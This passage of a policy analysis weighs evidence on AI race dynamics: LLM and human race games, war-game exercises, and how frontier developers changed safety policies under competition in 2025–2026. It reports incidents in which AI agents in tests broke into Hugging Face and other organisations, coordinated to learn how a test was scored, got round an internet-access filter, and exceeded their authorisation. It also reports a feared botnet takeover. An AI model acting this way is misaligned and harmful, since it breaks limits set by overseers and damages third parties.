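| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
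| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but played differently. The rival's previous choice best predicted what a person would do next, but it was one of the worst predictors of GPT-5.4-nano's next choice. The models also varied less than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players. Almost all of the two Claude models' games fell into two of them.

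Changing one sentence in the instructions could make the same model produce a careful or a reckless race. When the researchers described a model's company executive as willing to take risks instead of very cautious, Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks made almost no difference.

A model can also make plausible moves without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the race only 22% of the time. The seven models in the table may well understand the game better, but they had no money at stake, and Pham and colleagues do not treat the models' choices as a replacement for evidence from human players.

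The follow-up is more useful as a check on theory. Fernández Domingos and Han had built a model in which players gradually copy whichever strategy earns most. According to Pham and colleagues, the model's main settings predict Unsafe choices 99% of the time at a 10% maximum risk, 98% at 60% and only 2% at 90%. People showed no such drop between 60% and 90%. The model fits their behaviour best when earnings have very little influence on which strategies spread. The volunteers reacted to incentives much less precisely than the theory assumes, which is a reason to be cautious about the sharp thresholds in formal race models.

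### Intelligence Rising

Role-playing games include governments, companies, treaties and the possibility of state control, all of which the paid race leaves out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies, racing to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn they choose policies and divide up their research effort, and they can keep either secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

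Most games had 8 to 12 players, who came from think tanks, university courses, student groups, insurers and AI companies, among others. The paper's list of groups has no category for governments. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training for such work.

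The evidence comes from the memories of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper. They filled in reports on only 17 of the games, and they give rough frequencies instead of counts.

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Governments raced through companies, by funding them, buying from them or forming partnerships | Most games |
| Governments raced each other directly, often by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them | A large minority |
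| The American government used the Defense Production Act in its partnerships with companies | Very rarely |
| Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together | A few games, often with somebody breaking the agreement |
| The side that was behind attacked to stop the leader | Quite a few games |
| A team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern | Never |

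American players seldom took over companies completely. They usually formed a partnership late in the game, in which the government provided military protection. The company often kept the final decision about deployment, so the partnership would fail the stricter test of soft nationalisation. Chinese companies worked closely with their government from the start, and full nationalisation was easier in China.

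The facilitators thought nationalisation, especially when combined with an international agreement, gave the best chance of a good outcome because it solved the problem of coordinating companies. When neither government did much, American companies were more likely to win the race, but they often neglected safety and sometimes provoked a violent Chinese response. The attacks by the side that was behind partly support Katzke and Futerman's warning that a race for a decisive advantage invites sabotage or war.

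The most striking result is that players never delayed deployment, even though the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game and many players already worried about AI safety. Some groups did pause development before they reached AGI, and those games often went better. Players were apparently more willing to stop while AGI was still some way off.

### How the rules shaped the games

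Some of these results follow from how the designers set up the game. They intended companies to move ahead of governments unless governments acted early, and they made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality. They also gave teams winning conditions, which encouraged racing even among players who would have preferred to cooperate.

The rules also made state control harder for the United States. An American player who tried to nationalise a company might have to pass an extra check, which represented opposition in Congress or a legal challenge by the company. This is realistic, given the limits on the president's power to seize property. But American nationalisation was then rare partly because of the rules, so its rarity isn't independent evidence that Washington would leave AI to companies.

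Other results depended less on the games' rules. The Chinese government and company teams often sat together and planned their moves jointly, though nobody had told them to. The players were mostly European and American, so this shows what they believe about China, which may differ from what Chinese officials would do. They also tended to portray China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, rather than as the reckless rival that American politicians describe.

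### RAND's exercises with policymakers

A RAND exercise addresses much more directly how Washington would respond to a Chinese advance. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs. Participants played the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on national security. They first learned that China had started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for direct government support.

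Participants often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy rules to help American companies, and they suggested giving developers access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to check companies' technical claims and to have a framework for working with the companies. The company account predicts most of these remedies, but they involve a more active government than its supporters usually want. The report's key takeaways do not include public ownership.

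Participants disagreed about how to respond to China. Those who worried more about falling behind wanted to speed up American development or hold China's back. Those who stressed the dangers of AI were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. People who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Participants thus made opposite recommendations about the same Chinese programme, depending on what they already believed about AI, which fits the rationalisation account.

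However, the American company in the scenario asked for help, so participants did not have to decide whether to take over an unwilling company. They also chose from options that their simulated staff had prepared. Girven, who writes about the series for RAND, says its players include policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. The key takeaways do not separate officials' views from those of the other players.

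*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in the series, proposes better monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread, more biological surveillance and stronger counterintelligence. These measures would leave the government better informed without giving it control over developers.

### What players can show about governments

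The experiment can make it more plausible that officials or executives would rush if a rival did, but it cannot show how strongly they would react or whether advisers and laws would restrain them. Volunteers in a paid race decide alone, within two minutes, for a few pounds, while a government decides through departments, lawyers, budgets and elections.

Role-players are better at finding disputes that a formal model would leave out. In Intelligence Rising, the American government and technology companies often clashed over autonomous weapons, and in quite a few games a company agreed to build them in return for resources or favourable policy. The Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over the same issue in 2026, but Anthropic refused to agree. The games predicted the government's methods less well. Players almost never used the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to invoke less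 than two years after the last game.

Players who seize a company or break a treaty face no lawsuit, election or war, which may make them bolder than real officials. But they also do not feel the fear that a real crisis would cause, so it is hard to say in which direction the games' results are biased.

A better test would vary only whether there is a rival. Experimenters could compare volunteers who race to develop a technology with volunteers who develop it alone, under the same risk and with the same rewards for speed. RAND could keep the American company's request in the scenario for all its groups but remove the Chinese programme for half of them. If the groups facing China were more likely to leave the company in charge, that would support the company account, and if they were more likely to take control, the state account.

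## How AI companies have treated safety under competition

Frontier AI developers compete for real money, so their conduct is more direct evidence of how competition affects safety than a formal model or an experiment with paid participants. Outsiders can see only part of that conduct, and much of what they know about it comes from the companies themselves.

### What outsiders can measure

Developers do not regularly publish what they spend on safety, how many people work on it or how much computing power those people get. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and explaining risks, but he gave no number. Gan's figure of 5% of computing power is an assumption.

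Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by 30 November 2026 Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Most of the first group had been training models or running them for customers, so the move shifted staff away from capabilities. Outsiders cannot calculate what share of the company works on safety, because they don't know the sizes of the teams these employees left and joined. Some of the work also protects Anthropic's business. The company fixed more than 18,000 security issues and built restricted computing clusters, both of which make it harder for criminals and competitors to steal a model.

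The best-known figure for computing power devoted to safety comes from OpenAI, which pledged in July 2023 to give 20% of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that share, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. Published research is easier to count. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 dealt with safety. That figure is an imperfect measure of companies' work, because university researchers wrote many of those papers and a company may keep its own safety research private.

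After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it for research on more capable successors, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait is therefore roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. The difference is a rare hint of how much competition shortens the wait, though part of it may come from caution about an untried rule, since Amodei calls the 14-day rule an experiment.

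Faster development also gives safety staff less time to study each gain in ability. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, safety staff have about half as long to study each gain, so a company could add people to safety work and still fall behind.

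### Shorter testing at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a forthcoming model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said they had six months to do so, and that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper attributed the change to competition and described OpenAI as racing three other American companies, Meta, Google and xAI.

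A shorter testing period can still include as much testing, because software can run more checks in a day than a team could in a month. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that OpenAI was relying more on automated tests to speed up product development, though it had not abandoned testing by people. But automated tests mostly check for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and the tester's account of GPT-4 suggests that some dangers take time to find.

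The same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company said it "may adjust" its requirements if "another frontier AI developer" released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised that it would:

1. confirm that the risks had really changed;
2. announce publicly that it was making an adjustment;
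3. judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
4. keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The second condition should make any use of the clause visible. The third is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous model adds less to the overall risk when another is already available. If every developer adopted this rule, the least careful one could lower the standard for all.

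The clause doesn't name a country, although OpenAI had named the Chinese Communist Party as the rival a month earlier, in Lehane's requests to the White House. The clause would apply to DeepSeek as much as to xAI, so it is poor evidence that China in particular led OpenAI to allow itself weaker safeguards.

Critics quoted by Fortune (2025) objected to the revision's competitor clause and to its removal of compulsory testing for a model's ability to spread disinformation. The revision also dropped the two lowest of OpenAI's four risk levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that these levels had little effect, since OpenAI already allowed the release of medium-risk models, but criticizes the company for no longer treating unknown dangers as a separate category. OpenAI would now add new dangers to the framework once it had identified them.

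### Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause

Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, listed capability levels and the protections that each required. If a model reached a level before the protections were ready, Anthropic would pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with a roadmap of safety goals and published risk reports, and set out a process for external review of the reports. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that if Anthropic believes it does not lead its competitors, it no longer promises to pause.

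Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its new policy, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Fudenberg and Koh model this difficulty.

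Neither Kaplan nor that passage of the policy names a country. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The second reason suggests that it was thinking mainly of American companies, since American regulation could hold back OpenAI or Google but not a developer in Beijing. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently doubted that any one company could slow down without help from regulators. When Anthropic discusses American computing power, however, it names the Chinese Communist Party and urges democracies not to make it easier for the party to catch up.

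People disagree about how firm a promise Anthropic broke. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a supporter who had pushed for the change pointed out that earlier versions had let the company revise its key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The supporter accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was binding. TheZvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some close observers now think such commitments are worthless.

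AI developers must meet their legal duties even when rivals do less. They now write separate documents to meet these duties. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models regulated by the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Those extra practices are the most vulnerable to competition.

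### The incidents of 2026 and the pauses that followed

Anthropic paused some of its work later in the year despite its weaker promise. The most visible increases in safety effort at both Anthropic and OpenAI came after models had caused problems.

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

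OpenAI responded in August by pausing part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. Six days later it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, so the pause cannot have delayed the release for long.

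OpenAI went further in September. On 20 September an agent in training got round a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI responded by stopping that training run and then pausing all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Shelving the model is stronger evidence of restraint than the August pause, because OpenAI gave up a planned release.

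Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August it said it had stopped external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning exercises for several weeks.

In all these cases, a company stopped an activity that had gone wrong or seemed likely to. Pacing would require a developer to slow down even when nothing had recently gone wrong.

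### The staff letter and Amodei's limit on slowing

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter on automated AI research, in which AI does the work of developing AI. According to IFP, they asked the American government to build the capacity to pace this research through international coordination, rather than relying on their own employers to slow down alone. An assessment of the letter, summarised in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, found good evidence of progress towards fully automating this research. The evidence was less clear on how much full automation would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be, and the assessment recommended that governments prepare.

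Amodei's essay followed in September. He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models by studying the weak ones available then, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

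Anthropic's CEO proposed three steps to slow AI development. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, to check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Finally, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian countries, including China. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed. Musk endorsed pacing development, but he expected research to continue and thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

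Amodei would slow AI development only as far as the US lead over China allows, and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he considers losing that lead a serious danger to national security. He later estimated that the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Even if American companies gave up all of it, they would gain at most the lower end of the one to two years he hopes for. He wants to widen the lead through tighter chip controls and better protection against theft, but he expects these measures to take effect over three to five years, and the botnet he describes could arrive much sooner.

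Critics dispute the limit from several directions:

- Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that the lead is short but thinks safety needs many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown.
- Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing how a small advantage in models would become military domination. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, Bauschard asks, why assume that the United States would still control it?
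- ChinaTalk argues that the limit is less strict than it appears, because Chinese developers learn from American models.

ChinaTalk's argument depends on how the Americans slow down. If they built models at full speed but tested each for six months longer before release, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, and the true gap might hardly change. If Americans instead used less computing power for research, they would lose part of their lead, though probably not all of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete regulations safety campaigners want would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that the US could adopt many safety measures without using up a lead of several months.

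### Anthropic's delay in November

The clearest case of a frontier developer slowing down without a new incident is Anthropic's decision to move pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei (2026) announced the decision on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He said that no incident or credible concern had prompted it, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if safety work was not far enough along by January.

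If the American lead over China is 6 to 12 months, a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of it. The actual loss is probably smaller because, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) points out, smaller-scale research continues during the delay. But Anthropic could lose its place among American competitors in six weeks, since they are rarely more than a few months apart.

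Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. Anthropic's account has some support. In October, the company had already told investors in its share prospectus that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there could bring legal penalties. Evaluators inside Anthropic might eventually confirm such dates, but TheZvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not yet given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

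### Why the companies slowed

Incidents best explain the timing of OpenAI's pauses, because competition was much the same in June and August, and the attack on Hugging Face happened between those months. Incidents explain Anthropic's November delay less well, although Amodei had written that every developer should act as if the attack had happened to it.

Commercial motives may also have helped keep GPT-6.1 Astra from release. The model exceeded its instructions, and businesses do not want to buy an agent that does that. Longer testing for dangers that customers do not notice would be better evidence that a company cares about more than sales.

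Liability is a plausible motive, but there is little evidence for it. OpenAI could have faced large claims if the agents had done more damage at Hugging Face. Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. This suggests that he does not see safety rules as a way to escape lawsuits. The antitrust lawsuits over pacing discourage companies from exercising restraint together.

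Evidence of how investors view safety measures is mixed. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that such measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Prospectuses list many remote risks, but this warning confirms that Anthropic sees a trade-off. Yet its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. Index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, but it suggests that they did not consider it a serious loss.

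Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for pacing. A slowdown that keeps companies in the same order benefits the leader. This is a reason for outsiders to set the rules, as Karpf wants, although a company can also believe in a policy that benefits it.

Evidence of sincere concern about safety is strongest where people or companies stood to lose by slowing down. The employees who signed the letter asked for slower growth in an industry that pays them, and some probably hold shares in it. Amodei says that Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. He also says that safety practices can help a company recruit, and that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, those companies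 become more interested in it. It is then hard to tell whether a company adopts a practice out of concern about safety or to attract staff.

Amodei's remark about Mythos is also the most direct claim that rivals gained from a competitor's restraint, but it comes from the company that held back. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's incident of 20 September. It must have prepared the model earlier, so the release shows that Anthropic did not wait for OpenAI, but not that it sped up. There is no sign that Chinese developers used the pauses to catch up, since Wang's estimate for November is close to those from the spring and summer. However, the pauses lasted only weeks and the estimates differ from each other by months, so a small change could easily go undetected.

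### Evidence from structural biology

Nobody can compare a frontier AI developer under competitive pressure with the same developer without it. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2025) came closer to such a comparison in *Race to the Bottom*, a study of structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish them first. These researchers deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which also holds standard measures of each structure's quality.

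Hill and Stein used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how important its structure would be. The more promising proteins attracted more competing teams, and scientists finished their structures faster but at lower quality. The lower quality probably wasn't because these proteins were harder to study, since harder projects should take longer.

The study also had a comparison group of scientists in programmes set up to map many proteins, who had less reason to care about publishing first. Among them, the link between a protein's promise and hurried, poorer work was weaker. That makes it more likely that competition caused much of the effect, although nobody assigned rivals to scientists at random.

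*Scooped!*, a companion study by Hill and Stein, measured what scientists lose by coming second. Teams that lost a race still received about 45% of the citations that the two papers earned together. Scientists they surveyed expected to lose considerably more. People may therefore rush because they overestimate the benefit of being first. This possibility matters for AI if Furman is right that the race has no finish line.

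The study makes it more plausible that an AI developer would cut testing to beat a rival, but the size of the effect it found cannot be applied to AI. A poor protein structure misleads later researchers, who can replace it with a better one, while an unsafe model can harm people before anyone corrects it. The risk of such harm might make a developer more careful than a biologist, or less careful if outsiders bear most of the harm. The few very large AI companies also have customers and reputations to protect and regulators to answer to, unlike the thousands of small teams in the study. AI has no equivalent of the archive's standard quality scores, so researchers could not repeat the study on frontier models even if they had enough cases.

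### American rivals and Chinese rivals

The companies' own words rarely support the idea that China forced them to lower their safety standards.

| Action | Effect on safety effort | Rival identified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shorter testing, 2025 | Less time for testers | Meta, Google and xAI, according to the Financial Times |
| OpenAI's competitor clause, 2025 | Allows weaker safeguards | "Another frontier AI developer" |
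| Anthropic's removal of its pledge, 2026 | Ends a promise to pause | "Competitors", with no country named |
| Amodei's limit on pacing, 2026 | Restricts how far democracies can slow | China |
| Anthropic's six-week delay, 2026 | More time for safety | American companies and, further behind, Chinese ones |

The gaps between competitors also make American rivals a more likely source of pressure than Chinese ones. Most decisions about testing and release concern days or weeks. A developer that spends another month on testing can lose its place to an American company a few weeks behind, but not to a Chinese one six months behind. Alberto goes further in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, writing that two American companies dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead.

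Chinese companies compete for customers who need a cheap model more than the best one. Kumari cites figures suggesting that some Chinese models can do about 75% of the engineering tasks tracked by one measurement firm, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. This competition pushes prices down, and lower profits could leave less money for safety. But a company facing cheaper rivals also has reason to compete on reliability, and cutting a week of testing would barely reduce a fivefold difference in cost.

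Rivalry with China matters more for long delays and for the rules that governments will accept. Amodei's limit hardly affects a six-week delay, but it applies to a slowdown of a year or more, which could use up the American lead. A common rule could stop American companies from racing each other, but opponents argue that it would let China pass them all. China can therefore add to the pressure on a developer even when no Chinese model is close to overtaking it, because the rivalry makes Washington less willing to restrain the developer's American competitors.
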